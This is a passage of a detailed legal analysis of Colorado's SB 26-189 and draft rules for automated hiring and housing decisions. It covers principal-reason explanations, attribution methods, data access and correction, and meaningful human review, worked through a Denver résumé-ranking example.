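Having to disclose inferences may lead companies to stop making some of them. For example, an employer that has to write "we inferred your socioeconomic status from your address" may decide to stop making that inference.

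Under the requirement in the missing-information row, a deployer had to identify what was missing, but it didn't have to accept that information until the person requested human review.

MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* points out that generic principal reasons, such as "internal policies", would not be enough. The standard was still fairly low. The August draft accepted "health condition information" as a specific reason, although someone who reads that can't tell which condition the company meant or whether they have it.

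Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, objected to this kind of answer in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on October 24. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to the decision instead of categories of data, because people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can investigate and challenge them. The request is reasonable and would usually take little extra work. An employer could write "two years of experience in similar jobs" instead of "experience", and only the longer version would let the applicant notice that the tool missed a job.

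Companies may argue that the Department had no authority to require principal reasons, because the 2024 Act expressly required them and the legislature left that requirement out of its replacement. The Department can answer that section 1704(4) allows it to set standards for describing the tool's role, and that the legislature wanted consumers to receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions". This answer is good when the tool produced a score, because "software gave you a low score" is hardly meaningful without a reason. It is weaker when the main reason had nothing to do with the tool, such as a bad interview, because the statute requires only a description of the decision.

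### How to find the principal reasons for a score

Suppose the Denver tool adds up points. To explain a score, the vendor can compare it with the score of a reference applicant, such as the average of the people whose résumés the recruiter read. For each factor, it calculates:

points gained or lost = weight × (applicant's value − reference applicant's value)

If the tool gives 2 points for each year of experience, and the rejected applicant has two years while the reference applicant has six, experience costs the rejected applicant 8 points. The full comparison might look like this:

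| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Reference applicant's score | 75 |
| Less experience | −8 |
| Missing certificate | −5 |
| Employment gap | −4 |
| Better skills test | +3 |
| Rejected applicant's score | 61 |

The principal reasons for the rejection are the factors that lowered the score most. Experience and the certificate account for 13 of the 17 points lost, so the employer has to mention both. The August draft didn't specify how many reasons to give, and adding the gap would take only a few words. The skills test isn't a reason for the rejection because it raised the score.

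The listed reasons depend on the reference applicant. If that person also lacked the certificate, their score would be 70, and the certificate would drop off the list because both applicants lack it. Compared with that person, the rejected applicant would lose 8 points for experience and 4 for the gap, gain 3 on the skills test, and still score 61. A vendor could hide an awkward reason by choosing a reference applicant to whom it also applies. The August draft had no rule about the comparison. For this employer, the natural choice is someone whose résumé the recruiter opened, because the rejected applicant wants to know why the recruiter didn't open theirs.

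The applicant may also want to know what would have changed the result. Suppose the person ranked 20th scored 72. Recovering the points lost for experience would have raised the applicant's score only to 69. With the certificate as well, the applicant would have scored 74, and the recruiter would have read the résumé. The August draft didn't require this explanation, but it let deployers add information that helps people understand the decision, such as how common each score was.

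### Why complex models are harder to explain

In a points formula, each factor lowers the score by the same amount whatever else is on the résumé. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so there is more than one way to calculate how much each one contributed to a low score.

Suppose a neural network that doesn't use a skills test also scores the reference applicant at 75 and the rejected applicant at 61, a difference of 14 points. Having less experience lowers the score by 6 points regardless of the other factors. A missing certificate alone lowers it by 1 point and an employment gap alone doesn't change it, but together they lower it by 8, because the model subtracts points for a gap only when the applicant has no certificate.

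Engineers call the techniques for dividing a score among its causes "attribution methods". A simple one starts with the reference applicant and makes one change at a time, for example by removing the certificate and recording how far the score falls. Another starts with the rejected applicant and fixes one problem at a time. A third, Shapley values, comes from game theory and averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could happen. Removing the certificate lowers the score by 1 point in the half of the orders where it happens before the gap appears, and by 8 points in the other half, so its average effect is a drop of 4.5 points.

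| Method | Less experience | Missing certificate | Employment gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reference applicant | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Fix the rejected applicant | 6 | 8 | 7 | 21 |
| Shapley values | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14 |

The gap had no effect under the first method but mattered more than experience under the second. The results differ because the methods measure different things. The second is closest to what a rejected applicant can use, since it measures how much each improvement would have helped. Only the Shapley values add up to the actual loss of 14 points, which makes them attractive, but that doesn't mean the gap's true effect was 3.5 points.

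In this example the employer can give a better explanation than any row of the table by writing, "You have a gap in employment and no certificate, and together these lowered your score by 8 points." It can do this because the model has only three factors. With 30 factors there are more than a billion combinations, so software estimates Shapley values from a sample, and the result depends partly on the sample. Some combinations also make no sense. If the software changes years of experience without changing the list of past jobs, it may score a hypothetical applicant with ten years of experience and no past jobs.

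The vendor should therefore choose a method and a reference applicant before anyone is rejected, use them for every applicant, and check that changing the factors given as reasons changes the score. An employer that tried several methods and reported the least embarrassing reasons would risk violating the August draft's requirement that the reasons be accurate.

### If the deployer can't explain the tool

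Under the August draft, a deployer did not comply if it couldn't explain how the tool materially influenced the decision or how it used the person's data, or if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons. Fisher Phillips concluded that employers can't use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if the vendor can't supply the principal reasons for its output.

This advice is sound, though an employer could argue against it. However opaque the tool, the employer can easily explain how it influenced the Denver decision, because the recruiter read only the top 20 résumés. The August draft's wording supports this argument a little, since one provision refers to the reasons why the tool "materially influenced" the decision, which aren't the same as the reasons for a low score. But the draft separately required the principal reasons for the adverse outcome and, if a score was one of them,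 the data behind it, so telling an applicant "You ranked 140th" isn't enough.

The rule requires an accurate account of the main reasons for the outcome, which does not necessarily exclude neural networks. A vendor has a decent case that it can give such an account if it has tested its attribution method, but a much weaker case if it relies on a language model's own explanation without testing that too.

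Even if the vendor fails to supply what the employer needs, the employer still owes the applicant an explanation by March 31.

### What the Denver employer might send

If the tool uses the points formula, the employer could meet the August draft's requirements with a letter like this:

> On March 1, 2027, we rejected your application for a job as an office coordinator. We used software to score and rank all 200 applications by how well they matched the job description. You scored 61 out of 100 and ranked 140th. Our recruiter read only the 20 highest-ranked résumés, so nobody here read yours. We used no other software to make this decision. The main reasons for your score were that you have two years of experience in similar jobs, you did not list a bookkeeping certificate, and your résumé shows a 14-month gap between jobs. The software took this information from your résumé. It also used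 the answers and skills test on your application form. You can ask for the personal data we used and have us correct it if it is wrong. You can also ask for a person to review and reconsider our decision, where that is commercially reasonable. You can use this link to do either, or to find out the software's name, version and developer, what kinds of personal data it used and where the data came from.

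The August draft required employers to describe the role of any human reviewers, and the whole disclosure had to be accurate. Few employers will want to tell an applicant that nobody at the company read their application, but if that is what happened, a vaguer sentence such as "our hiring team used software to assist its review" would mislead the applicant.

The letter uses the phrase "did not list" because the tool can't distinguish an applicant who has no certificate from one who forgot to mention it. The tool may also have failed to read a certificate that was listed, for example in the second column of a two-column résumé. In that case, the wording shows the applicant what to challenge.

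The statute alone might require much less. The employer could try to satisfy its first part by writing, "We rejected your application. Software ranked the applicants, and we read only the highest-ranked résumés." This notice is plain and true, but it gives the applicant nothing to check.

### Requests for more information

The August draft required deployers to make the details about the tool and its data available immediately, either online or through a toll-free number. A deployer that also accepted requests by mail or email had ten business days to answer them by the same means. The adopted rules give deployers 15 days to answer a request for more information, according to Staney. That is about as long as ten business days, which usually span two weeks.

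Most employers will find it easiest to put everything on one page. The page has to identify the version that ranked the person asking. If the vendor releases a new version on March 20, the Denver employer can't replace the old version number on the page, because the version it used in February produced the score of 61.

The August draft also required enough detail to give people "a meaningful understanding" of the data. The terms "credit score" and "criminal history" were detailed enough, but "background information" presumably would not be.

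### Does the deployer have to name every source?

The Denver employer's tool uses only the résumé and the application form, so the employer can write that all the data came from the applicant.

Suppose instead that the vendor adds work histories from a data broker, which bought them from a payroll company. The August draft required the employer to name both companies. The interim draft still required names, and its presumption that a deployer knows its vendor's sources also covered a broker's suppliers.

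The Chamber bases one of its arguments for disclosing only categories of sources on the Act's wording. The Act requires disclosure of the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data, and Crenshaw contends that the word "categories" would be unnecessary if deployers had to name every source. This isn't convincing, because "categories" describes the data. If the employer names the payroll company, the applicant still doesn't know whether it supplied job titles, salaries or dates of employment. The legislature also specifically authorized rules on how deployers disclose sources.

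Crenshaw also points out that Colorado's existing privacy law works with categories, so companies would need a second, more detailed system for ADMT. That is a burden, but naming each source tells applicants whom to contact about an error, which a category such as "employment data providers" does not. If the payroll company wrongly recorded that the applicant left a job in 2022 instead of 2024, the Denver employer can correct only its own copy, and the next employer to buy the payroll company's data will get the same wrong date.

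The Chamber has a stronger argument against the presumption. The Act requires these details only to the extent that the developer gives the deployer the necessary information. Section 1702 requires the vendor to help, but a broker that only supplies data may not be a developer, and if it isn't, the Act doesn't require it to reveal where the data came from. A rule that presumes the employer knows something neither it nor its vendor can find out is hard to reconcile with the statute.

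A fair compromise would be to require deployers to name every source that they or their vendors know or could discover by asking. The adopted rule comes close to this if it lets a deployer rebut the presumption by showing that it asked and the broker refused. If the presumption is absolute, a deployer would have a good argument against it in court. Until it has checked the adopted text, an employer that buys outside data should ask its vendor for the sources' names and keep the reply.

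### What a deployer may withhold

Section 1704(5) lets a deployer withhold trade secrets and information that state or federal law protects from disclosure, but the deployer must notify the consumer if it does. The August draft largely repeated this rule. It didn't require a deployer to cite the law it relies on or to provide a substitute, although it required both of developers that withhold information from their customers.

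The trade-secret exception shouldn't excuse a deployer from giving reasons. The weight that a vendor's formula gives to each year of experience may well be a trade secret, but the fact that an applicant has only two years of experience is not, and the employer can state it without revealing the weight. Whether the score is a trade secret is less clear, because one letter reveals very little about the formula, but someone who compared many letters could work out part of it.

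A data broker's name could be a trade secret if competitors would benefit from knowing it. The employer could then leave out the name, but it would have to write something like, "We bought some of your work history from another company, and we are withholding its name as a trade secret."

The exception in section 1704(7), which protects fraud prevention and similar programs, also covers disclosures that federal law prohibits. Unlike subsection (5), it doesn't require the deployer to tell the consumer that it has withheld information. The difference makes sense because a notice that a bank is withholding information for money-laundering reasons would tip off the customer.

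Both exceptions cover only the information that qualifies. A bank that withholds one input must still describe its decision and the role of the software, unless that description would reveal protected information.

### Retaliation

The August draft prohibited deployers from retaliating against people who used their rights under sections 1704 and 1705. An employer could not reject the Denver applicant's next application because the applicant had requested the tool's name. A landlord could not refuse to renew a lease because the tenant had asked why the deposit was so high.

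The Act itself has no such prohibition. The Department would have to defend the prohibition as a way of implementing the rights in those two sections, and the argument is fairly strong, since people won't request information if they expect to be penalized for asking. Proving a violation would be harder, because the employer could reject the next application for many lawful reasons, and an applicant would rarely know that a note about the earlier request was in the file. An employer can reduce the risk by keeping these requests out of the system that recruiters use and out of any data that the ranking tool reads.

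## Access to personal data and correction of errors

The Denver employer's rejection letter gives reasons, such as a 14-month gap between jobs, but an applicant who suspects a mistake needs to see the data behind them. Section 1705(1)(a) addresses this indirectly by letting a consumer ask the deployer, after an adverse outcome, for "instructions for requesting personal data" and for correcting data that is "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". The process must be consistent with section 6-1-1306 of the Colorado Privacy Act, which lists people's rights over their data.

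Read literally, this requires the deployer only to send instructions, so an employer could explain how to request the data and then refuse the request. The legislature can hardly have meant that, because the next paragraph refers to a "right to request correction" and section 1704 requires deployers to explain "consumer rights". But the wording leaves the privacy act and the attorney general's rules to define most of what those rights include. The rules on these rights were in Rule 7 of the August draft and Rule 8 of the interim draft, and a deployer should check the details of both against the adopted text.

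### What the privacy act already gives

Colorado's 2021 privacy act applies to "controllers", the companies that decide why and how to process personal data. According to FPF (2026), the act lets people find out whether a controller is processing their data, see the data, correct it and have it deleted.

People can also opt out of profiling that leads to important decisions, unless a human reviewer considers the data or the output and has the authority to change the result. A reviewer who approves the output without any meaningful consideration doesn't count.

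SB 26-189 borrows from this list but changes who has the rights and when.

| | Privacy act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| When people can ask | Once a controller processes their data | After an adverse outcome that a covered ADMT materially influenced |
| Employees and job applicants | Not covered | Covered for correction, unclear for access |
| Companies that aren't controllers under the privacy act | No duty | Must correct data if they are deployers |
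| Deletion | Yes | No |
| Opting out | Yes, for some profiling | No |

The difference in timing can determine whether a correction is useful. If a landlord is subject to both laws, a prospective tenant can correct an error while the application is still pending, whereas the Denver applicant has to wait for the rejection. FPF asked the Department to clarify how the two correction rights interact, so that people have one right to use and companies can run one process.

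### Can a job applicant see the data?

The privacy act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting as employees or job applicants. Under section 1705(1)(b) of SB 26-189, that exclusion and three other exceptions in the privacy act "do not apply to the right to request correction". The paragraph doesn't mention access. An employer could argue that the legislature kept the exclusion for access, so the Denver applicant may correct a date in the file but has no right to see the file.

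This argument has some force, because the legislature would not have needed to lift the exclusion for correction if the Act's definitions alone gave applicants these rights. A court will be reluctant to treat the paragraph that lifts it as redundant.

Still, the Act's definition of "consumer" supports giving job applicants access to their data. It adopts the privacy act's basic definition without the exclusions, which are in a separate paragraph, and expressly adds employees and job applicants who live in Colorado. These consumers can ask for instructions for requesting their personal data, which would be of little use if the employer could refuse the request. Correction would also be nearly useless to someone who can't find out what the tool recorded.

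The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill describes a right "to request personal data" and a right to correction. Zweifel-Keegan's account of the Colorado rights mentions only correction, but the Colorado Department of Law (2026) says its rule clarifies rights "to access and correct Personal Data".

The August draft gave the access right to every consumer, with no exception for employment. In its example, the notice to the 77 applicants who don't get interviews has to explain that they can request their personal data. The interim draft kept the right. In its comments on that draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to what deployers must hand over, but not to applicants having the right.

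The Department's reading will probably survive a challenge, because the Act requires the attorney general to write rules on section 1705. If a court rejected that reading, rejected applicants could still learn the types, categories and sources of the data under section 1704, but not see the data itself.

### What the deployer has to hand over

The August draft required deployers to provide all the "specific pieces of Personal Data" used in the decision. These included every input about the person and the resulting rank, score, classification, recommendation, prediction or other inference. According to Crenshaw, Rule 8.3 of the interim draft kept this list and added profiles.

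The Denver employer would therefore have to provide the résumé, the answers on the application form, the skills test result, the score of 61 and the rank of 140th. It should also provide the entries the tool extracted from the résumé, such as "last job ended: June 2024", because the tool calculates the score from them, which makes them inputs too. Applicants are most likely to find a mistake they didn't already know about in these entries. An employer should check that a tool can export them before buying it.

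The August draft required deployers to provide the data in an intelligible form and a commonly used electronic format. They had to avoid incomprehensible internal codes and add explanations where necessary, so that an average person could decide whether to ask for a correction or a human review. An entry reading "EXP_SIM: 2" would need a note that it means two years of experience in similar jobs.

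### The objection to disclosing scores

The Chamber wants deployers to keep the scores themselves private. Crenshaw argues that scores often come from proprietary risk, credit or fraud models, and that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. Under the Chamber's proposal, a deployer would disclose only the categories of data that went into a score.

An outsider with enough people's data could work out a simple tool's formula. A formula that adds up 30 weighted factors and a constant has 31 unknown numbers, so solving for them would take the inputs and scores of at least 31 suitably different people. One rejected applicant couldn't do this alone, but a website that invited rejected applicants to upload their files might be able to. A complex machine-learning model would take far more data to work out.

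The fraud concern is weaker, because the Act's exceptions for fraud prevention already cover much of it.

The Act's trade secret exception helps the Chamber less, because section 1704(5) limits it to disclosures under "this section" and section 1705 has no equivalent for access requests. A deployer could reasonably object that the legislature wouldn't protect a secret in the rejection letter and then expose it to anyone who asked for their data. But the deployer would first have to show that one person's score is a trade secret.

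The wording of section 1705 also supports the Department's position. A score attached to an applicant's name fits the definition of personal data. The legislature expressly excluded scores from the right to correction, which it would have had no reason to do if scores weren't personal data. It wrote no such exclusion for the right of access.

The main argument for disclosure is that people can't contest information they can't see. Thornhill's comment in Contestability made the same argument about the reasons for a decision. An applicant who sees only the category "employment history" can't tell whether the tool recorded two years of experience or three. Disclosing only the inputs would reveal an error in the years of experience, but not a rank that someone copied from another applicant's file. The Chamber's proposal would also add little for scores, because people can already get the categories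 of data under section 1704.

Many companies will have to disclose outputs in California anyway. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the state's right of access includes the specific output and how the business used it, at least for tools that meet California's higher threshold. The Department should keep scores in Colorado's right of access, perhaps with a narrow exception for deployers that can show a real risk that someone could use the scores to reconstruct the model.

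### Facts can be corrected, but scores cannot

Section 1705(1)(c) does not require deployers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". In September, Crenshaw's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026) asked the Department to repeat this limit in its rules, so that a right to see a score wouldn't become a right to dispute it. The interim draft included the limit.

Suppose the Denver applicant's file shows that an office job ended in June 2024, but it ended in June 2025, and the applicant started a retail job in August 2025. The error adds 12 months to the employment gap, making it 14 months, and omits a year of relevant experience. The employer has to correct the date, but it doesn't have to replace the score of 61 with one the applicant thinks is fairer. The score can change only if the employer redoes the decision with the right date, which the applicant can request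 under the separate right to reconsideration.

Other entries are harder to classify.

| Entry in the file | Does the employer have to correct it? |
|---|---|
| "14-month gap", calculated from a wrong date | Yes, because the gap is a factual error too |
| An interviewer's note that the applicant "seemed bored" | No, this is an opinion |
| "Likely to quit within a year" | No, this is a prediction |
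| Another applicant's skills test result | Probably, because the mistake is about whose result it is |
| "Age 55", inferred from a graduation date, for someone who is 43 | Arguably, because age is a fact even if software guessed it |

The last entry is uncertain because the exclusion doesn't mention inferences. The word "prediction" more naturally describes a guess about what someone will do, although an employer could argue that it covers the inferred age. The Act doesn't define "protected evaluations". The phrase may refer to assessments that another law keeps confidential, and an employer that relies on it should be able to name that law.

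"Materially inaccurate" seems to cover data that is literally true but misleading. For example, a tenant's file may show an eviction case without showing that the court dismissed it. The landlord can't refuse to correct the entry just because someone did file the case.

The right to correct personal data doesn't depend on who made the mistake. An applicant who typed the wrong year on a résumé can ask the employer to correct it. But if the employer made its decision on March 1 and the applicant earned a bookkeeping certificate in April, the applicant can't use this right to add the certificate, because the data was accurate when the employer made the decision.

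### How people make a request

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft required the rejection letter to include a clearly labeled link directly to the instructions. The deployer also had to give a mailing address or a toll-free number and send the instructions within 24 hours to anyone who asked that way. The Chamber called the 24-hour deadline unrealistic for physical mail and asked for at least seven business days. The complaint is fair because a letter can arrive on a Friday afternoon, but a deployer can mostly avoid the problem by printing the instructions in its rejection letter.

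The August draft required deployers to offer at least two ways to make a request, suited to how people normally dealt with them. One had to be online if the deployer had a website or an app. A personal link to a web form was enough, even if the form wasn't on the public website. The form had to be available at any time, require as few steps as possible and describe all the rights. A deployer could ask people to log in to an existing account but not to create a new one.

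Someone with the knowledge to process requests also had to monitor them. An unattended inbox would not be enough.

### Checking who is asking

A résumé file can help someone impersonate the applicant, so the deployer has to confirm who is asking for it. The August draft required a "commercially reasonable" method, judged by the sensitivity of the data, the harm a mistake could cause and the cost of checking. A method that most similar businesses use for the same kind of data would probably qualify.

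Under the August draft, deployers had to check identity with data they already had where possible. The Denver employer could send a code to the email address on the application and would have little reason to ask for a passport. A deployer that collected more data could use it only for the identity check and had to delete it as soon as practical. Deployers couldn't charge for the check, so an employer that wanted a notarized statement would have to pay the notary.

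If the deployer still couldn't confirm someone's identity, it could refuse the request, but it had to describe what it had tried and how the person could fix the problem. It could not require an identity check from people who wanted only general information about the tool, such as its name and version.

### Who has to prove the error

The August draft allowed a deployer to ask for documents if it needed them to decide whether the data or the proposed correction was accurate. The deployer had to explain why it needed the documents and could use them only for that purpose.

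If the applicant's résumé lists June 2025 and the tool recorded June 2024, the employer already has proof of the error. If the résumé itself is wrong, the employer can reasonably ask for a pay stub or a letter from the former employer, because applicants could otherwise embellish their work histories after a rejection and present the changes as corrections.

The burden of proof shifted if the deployer hadn't received the data directly from the consumer and had no documentation to support it. The consumer's word was then enough to show that the data was wrong. An employer that bought a work history from a data broker might argue that the broker's record counts as documentation. Accepting that would defeat the rule, because almost any outside record could then serve as proof of its own accuracy. The employer should need independent evidence, such as confirmation from the company where the applicant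 worked.

The Chamber also warned that someone could keep a decision open indefinitely by submitting repeated correction requests, each with new documents. The August draft partly addressed this by letting deployers refuse a request if they had a good-faith, documented belief that it was fraudulent or abusive. But a second honest request with better evidence isn't abusive, and a limit of one request would penalize people who find errors one at a time.

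### The 45 days and the appeal

The August draft required deployers to report what they had done about an access or correction request "without undue delay" and within 45 days of receiving it. The draft did not provide for extensions. Crenshaw objects to the similar deadline for human review and points out that the privacy act allows extensions. A deployer could argue that those extensions also apply to access and correction requests, because requests under SB 26-189 must be consistent with that act.

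An access request followed by a correction request can take months. If the Denver applicant asks for the data on April 2, the employer has until May 17 to respond. If the applicant then finds the wrong date and asks for a correction on May 20, the next deadline is July 4, four months after the rejection. The employer will often have filled the job by then. The August draft required deployers to pause an adverse outcome during a correction "where possible". An employer can shorten the process considerably by letting applicants download their data from the page where they submit requests, once it has checked who they are.

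A deployer that refuses a request to provide or correct data must give its reasons and explain how to appeal the refusal under section 1306(3) of the privacy act. This appeal does not cover the rejection from the job.

### When another company holds the data

Sometimes the deployer doesn't have the data that needs correcting. For example, a landlord may receive only a credit score, while the credit bureau holds the mistaken record of a late payment that lowered it. Under Rules 8.3 and 8.4 of the interim draft, a deployer that doesn't possess or control the relevant data has fifteen days to send the consumer a list of every third party that does, the categories of data each one holds, and instructions for exercising rights with each.

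The consumer learns from the list both the tool's data sources and where to send a request. The deadline for providing the list is shorter than the usual 45 days, which makes sense when the consumer only uses it to start a second request to another company.

A deployer can't use the list to avoid its own duties. If the Denver vendor stores the applicants' résumés on the employer's behalf and has to follow the employer's instructions, the employer still controls the data and must get the file from the vendor instead of sending the applicant there.

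The Chamber objects that deployers can't trace every upstream company within 15 days. It proposes that they name only the company that supplied the data directly, and that they have 45 days to do it. The objection is strongest if "every third party" means anyone who has a copy. A former employer, a payroll company, several brokers and a background-check firm may all hold the same employment date, and the Denver employer has no way to find them all. The compromise for data sources would work here too, with the list covering only suppliers that the deployer knows or can identify by asking.

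With that limit, most deployers could meet a fifteen-day deadline, because a tool usually draws on the same few suppliers for everyone and the deployer can prepare the list in advance. If deployers named only the direct supplier, as the Chamber also proposed for data sources, people would often go to the vendor instead of the broker that holds the wrong date.

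## Human review and reconsideration

Correcting a wrong date changes the Denver employer's file but not its decision. To challenge the decision, the applicant needs the second right in section 1705, which gives consumers an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an adverse outcome, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Consumers can use this right even if all their data was accurate and they just think the decision was wrong.

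The human review that a consumer can request happens after the decision, whereas a review that helps a deployer show that its tool had no material influence has to happen before the decision.

The attorney general's rules on review were in Rule 7.7 of the August draft and Rule 8.7 of the interim draft. According to Staney, the adopted version keeps the August deadlines and bars AI from assisting the reviewer. Staney also links to a law blog post with "commercial reasonableness roadmap" in its URL, so the Department probably kept some version of its August factors for judging reasonableness. The remaining details come from the August draft and may have changed.

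### What makes a review meaningful

Under section 1701(15), the deployer designates a reviewer, who must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

- consider "relevant, available primary evidence";
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the tool's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors.

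The reviewer must meet all of these requirements. Even a well-trained customer service agent doesn't qualify if they can explain a rejection but not reverse it. The August draft added that upper management must not steer the reviewer's decision and that the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. An employer that told its reviewers to uphold at least 95% of rejections would violate the rule against steering.

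The Act doesn't define "primary evidence". The term most naturally means original material about the person, such as a résumé, a work sample or a rent ledger, rather than a score or profile that software derived from it. In the Denver case, the tool's profile of the applicant gives the wrong end date for an office job. The résumé has the right date, but a reviewer who reads only the profile will repeat the mistake. The word "available" presumably limits the review to what the employer already has and what the applicant sends, so the reviewer wouldn't have to call former employers.

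The Act doesn't specify how much training a reviewer needs. The August draft listed three training subjects: accurate and objective decision-making, the information the tool uses and its limits, and the field in which the reviewer is deciding. The reviewer's knowledge of the field also had to match the seriousness of the outcome. Someone who can judge applications for an office coordinator job may not know enough to judge whether a structural engineer should lose their job.

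A reviewer who "does not default to the system output" can still agree with the tool, because the phrase concerns how the reviewer reaches a result. This makes violations hard to detect. If a reviewer upholds 100 rejections in a row, the rejections may all have been sound, or the reviewer may never have opened a file. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, but that is weak evidence because a reviewer could also reverse decisions without reading anything. Specific reasons for upholding a decision are better evidence of real work than a high reversal rate.

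The reviewer learns about the tool largely from the developer's instructions. The Act doesn't require anyone to give the reviewer source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

Crenshaw argues that Rule 8.7 of the interim draft is too prescriptive because the statute requires "only" a trained individual with authority to override the decision. That summary leaves out the other three parts of the definition. A rule about subject knowledge is easy to justify, since people can't properly consider evidence they don't understand. The objection is stronger against the rules on retaliation and on who may serve as a reviewer, which have no counterpart in the definition. Fisher Phillips also listed the reviewer's qualifications among the areas where the August draft went "well beyond the statute".

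### Who can review, and with what help

The August draft required, "whenever feasible", a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor was a subordinate of the person who did. The Denver employer could use the manager who will supervise the new office coordinator, as long as that manager didn't reject the applicant. In a company with only one manager, an independent reviewer may not be feasible.

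The draft didn't prohibit a deployer from designating an employee of the tool's vendor as the reviewer. That person would understand the tool well but would have an interest in defending its scores, so an employer would be wise to choose someone else.

The Colorado Department of Law also provided in August that "ADMT may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review", but Staney describes the adopted rule as applying to AI. A tool that only translates or summarizes documents isn't ADMT under the Act, but it may well be AI. A reviewer who can't read an applicant's Spanish reference letter can therefore use translation software if the adopted ban covers only ADMT, but will need a human translator if it covers all AI.

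The ban is also hard to reconcile with another part of the August draft, which allowed a review to include correcting the tool and running it again. The two provisions are compatible if the tool can produce a new result but a human must judge the case without a software recommendation. An employer that fed the résumé into a second ranking tool and approved whatever it produced would clearly violate the ban.

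### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

The Act doesn't define commercial reasonableness. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that the duty is a matter of degree, so a deployer that can't afford a thorough review may still owe a smaller one. The Denver manager, for example, might have to read the résumé but not interview the applicant. The deployer can't drop any of the mandatory elements, because the review would then no longer be meaningful human review.

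The August draft listed seven factors to weigh together, none of them decisive:

- the type of review;
- the magnitude of the harm;
- whether the outcome is reversible;
- the value of reviewing the available evidence;
- the deployer's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review; and
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The deployer had to prove with "specific evidence" that a review wasn't commercially reasonable. An employer couldn't just reply that it receives too many applications.

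Suppose 18 of the 180 people whose résumés nobody opened ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour of a manager's time at $40 an hour. The reviews would take nine hours and cost $360. The employer would have trouble calling that unreasonable, especially because evidence no human has looked at has a high value. If all 180 asked, the reviews would take 90 hours and cost $3,600, and a small employer would have a stronger argument that they were unreasonable. The draft's reference to "marginal" cost helps applicants because one more review costs only $20. The employer would have to rely on its size and capacity to argue that the total cost matters.

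The August draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the harm was "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The deployer could rebut this presumption only with evidence that the review was technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

The draft didn't define a basic human need, but housing counted as one in its examples. Food and urgent medical care presumably qualify too. The Denver applicant probably can't use the presumption, because missing out on one office job doesn't prevent someone from earning a living elsewhere. An employee whom software selects for dismissal has a stronger argument, but it could still fail.

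"Irreversible" is a strict condition, and a tenant who loses one apartment can often find another, so a landlord could argue that refusing to renew a lease almost never qualifies. Yet the Department's own example applies the presumption to a lease non-renewal without asking whether the harm was irreversible. If the adopted rule keeps both the wording and the example, a tenant should cite the example to answer that argument.

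The draft was also unclear about whether a deployer that refuses a request for human review as commercially unreasonable must give reasons and explain how to appeal. Rule 7.6 required both for refusals, but its heading mentioned only requests for data and corrections. Its text on refusals referred to consumer rights under the Act generally, which include human review. A deployer should give its reasons whether or not the rule applies, since it would have to prove them to the attorney general anyway.

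### When checking the tool is enough

A reviewer first had to decide which kind of review could change the outcome. If the tool seemed to have malfunctioned, the review could consist of fixing it and repeating the decision. If the tool had used the wrong factors, lacked important information or been applied to an unusual case, the reviewer would likely have to consider new evidence from the consumer.

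In one of the August draft's examples, a property management company uses a tool to decide which low-income tenants' leases to renew. The tool uses violations of the rental agreement and two years of rent payments to predict that one tenant is unlikely to pay, and the company declines to renew. The tenant requests the data and finds that the record lists violations but omits that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the tool again would be useless because it would still lack the results of the investigation, so the reviewer has to weigh the proof that the tenant sends.

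In another example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, and the store's software denies the application. The shopper asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score is below the card's minimum and confirms the denial, which is all the draft required.

The tenant had evidence that the tool never considered and that could change the result. The shopper offered no such evidence, and the card had a fixed minimum credit score. If the shopper had shown that the score belonged to someone else with the same name, checking the software would no longer have been enough.

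The store card example is still hard to reconcile with the Act. According to the draft, the reviewer didn't need to conduct "a substantive review of the underlying evidence", but the statutory definition requires every reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. The Department could answer that nothing else in the file is relevant once the score is below the minimum. That answer works for a fixed minimum, but it would be a bad general rule because a tool can work as its maker intended and still be wrong about a person.

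A reply like the store's would confirm only that the tool's arithmetic was correct, because the Denver employer's cutoff is based on the tool's own ranking. The employer would be telling the applicant that the software ran without errors, that the applicant scored 61 and that the person ranked 20th scored 72. The applicant has also pointed out a wrong date, which is the kind of evidence that required a fuller review in the lease example.

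The draft included a second version of the lease example, in which all the data is correct. The tenant has no violations and has always paid rent in full and on time, but the tool still predicts trouble. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and must audit the tool unless the company meets a "particularly high burden" of showing that an audit isn't commercially reasonable. If the audit finds a fault, the company corrects the tool and repeats the decision. If it can't correct the tool effectively, the reviewer considers the tenant's evidence from scratch.

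NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued in July that a reviewer should evaluate the decision and its primary evidence and shouldn't have to "re-derive or audit the technical output of the system". The second lease example supports this argument, because an employee can read two years of rent payments in ten minutes but probably can't audit a vendor's model. Starting with the rent payments would be quicker and fairer to this tenant. The company should still have someone investigate the tool, because the same fault may have caused other tenants to lose their homes, but one tenant's review shouldn't have to wait for that.

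### The Denver request

Suppose the employer lets applicants download their data immediately, and the rejected applicant finds the wrong date. On April 5, 2027, the applicant asks the employer to correct it and to have a human review the decision. The August draft required a single mechanism for both requests. The mechanism also had to let people explain why they wanted a review, identify the information they contested and add evidence.

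| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The employer rejects the applicant |
| April 5 | The applicant requests a correction and a human review |
| April 15 | Last day for the employer to confirm that it received the review request and explain how it will handle it |
| May 20 | Last day for the employer to complete the review and send its answer |

The 10-day and 45-day periods both run from the day the employer receives the request. Neither the Act nor the August draft set a deadline for the applicant to ask, so the applicant could have waited until the fall. But waiting is risky because an employer can more easily argue that a review is pointless long after the position is gone.

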